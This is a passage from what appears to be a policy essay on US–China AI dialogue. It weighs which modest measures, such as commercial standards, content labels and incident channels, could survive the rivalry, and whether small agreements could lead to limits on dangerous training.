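- Standards bodies should work on reliability and resistance to attack, confined to the safety of commercial products.
- An industry group that labels the origin of digital content should bring in Chinese companies, or open a separate track for them.
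- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as compute thresholds, registration of models and the use of AI to test AI.

Commercial standards and content labels easily pass the four tests. Compute thresholds don't, and the researchers sensibly leave them to people who can't bind their governments. The researchers also found only weak overlap on subjects including controls on inputs such as computing power, and disclosure of information about AI systems. These subjects are close to those covered by the first two tests, so the documents and the incentives support much the same conclusion.

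### Does separable mean minor?

Siddiqui and colleagues concede that dialogue may not be most valuable in the areas where the two countries have common ground. The same concern applies to the four tests, which favour measures that don't reduce either side's power. R Street approves of talks on shared concerns, crisis channels and military AI partly because none of these would "constrain American AI development". A critic could object to them for the same reason. If the greatest danger comes from how fast both countries are building stronger models, the measures that pass the tests do not address it. Chris McGuire, who does not favour a grand bargain, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the two countries can achieve in their present relationship.

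The objection is right about training limits but goes too far. The tests count against measures that shift power, but a measure can prevent enormous harm without shifting power. A pandemic started with mail-order DNA could kill millions of people in both countries. An accidental AI attack could also escalate, since some military and nuclear communications share networks with ordinary ones, and Al-Sayed notes that US policy leaves open a nuclear response to very severe non-nuclear attacks. A sceptic can still doubt that these disasters are likely, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses that doubt in its title. But such doubt is a reason to think a measure matters little, whether or not it can be separated from the rivalry.

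Others accept that the first steps are small but value them for what they might lead to. The argument for a "habit of talking", as Kelly and colleagues call it, is that officials will handle a crisis better if they have dealt with each other before. Sullivan thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments, even if it is "quite modest at first". In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their unofficial work in China on testing frameworks and relationships as the foundation for serious talks on loss of control.

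R Street also believes that talks can lead to limits, but it fears that outcome. It warns that the naval limits of the 1920s and the ban on biological weapons began with talks. The 1963 hotline came shortly before the partial test ban, but the missile crisis may explain both. But 25 years of US–China maritime meetings haven't led to limits on either navy. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a former US diplomat says past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues.

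The argument that an incident channel could help lead to a limit on dangerous training is more convincing when it rests on specific capabilities instead of goodwill. A working channel would require a shared definition of an incident, companies that report to their governments, and technicians in each capital who know whom to call. A limit on dangerous training would need all of these, plus a way to check compliance, which the channel would not provide.

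In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, say a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect that after an AI accident with a large death toll, an American president would go straight to Xi and demand that China stop. Jeremie Harris says the United States doesn't have the technology to confirm that China had done so. If they are right, the two presidents would have to negotiate with whatever definitions, contacts and measuring devices their officials had prepared. Small agreements would supply the definitions and contacts, but somebody would still have to build the measuring devices.
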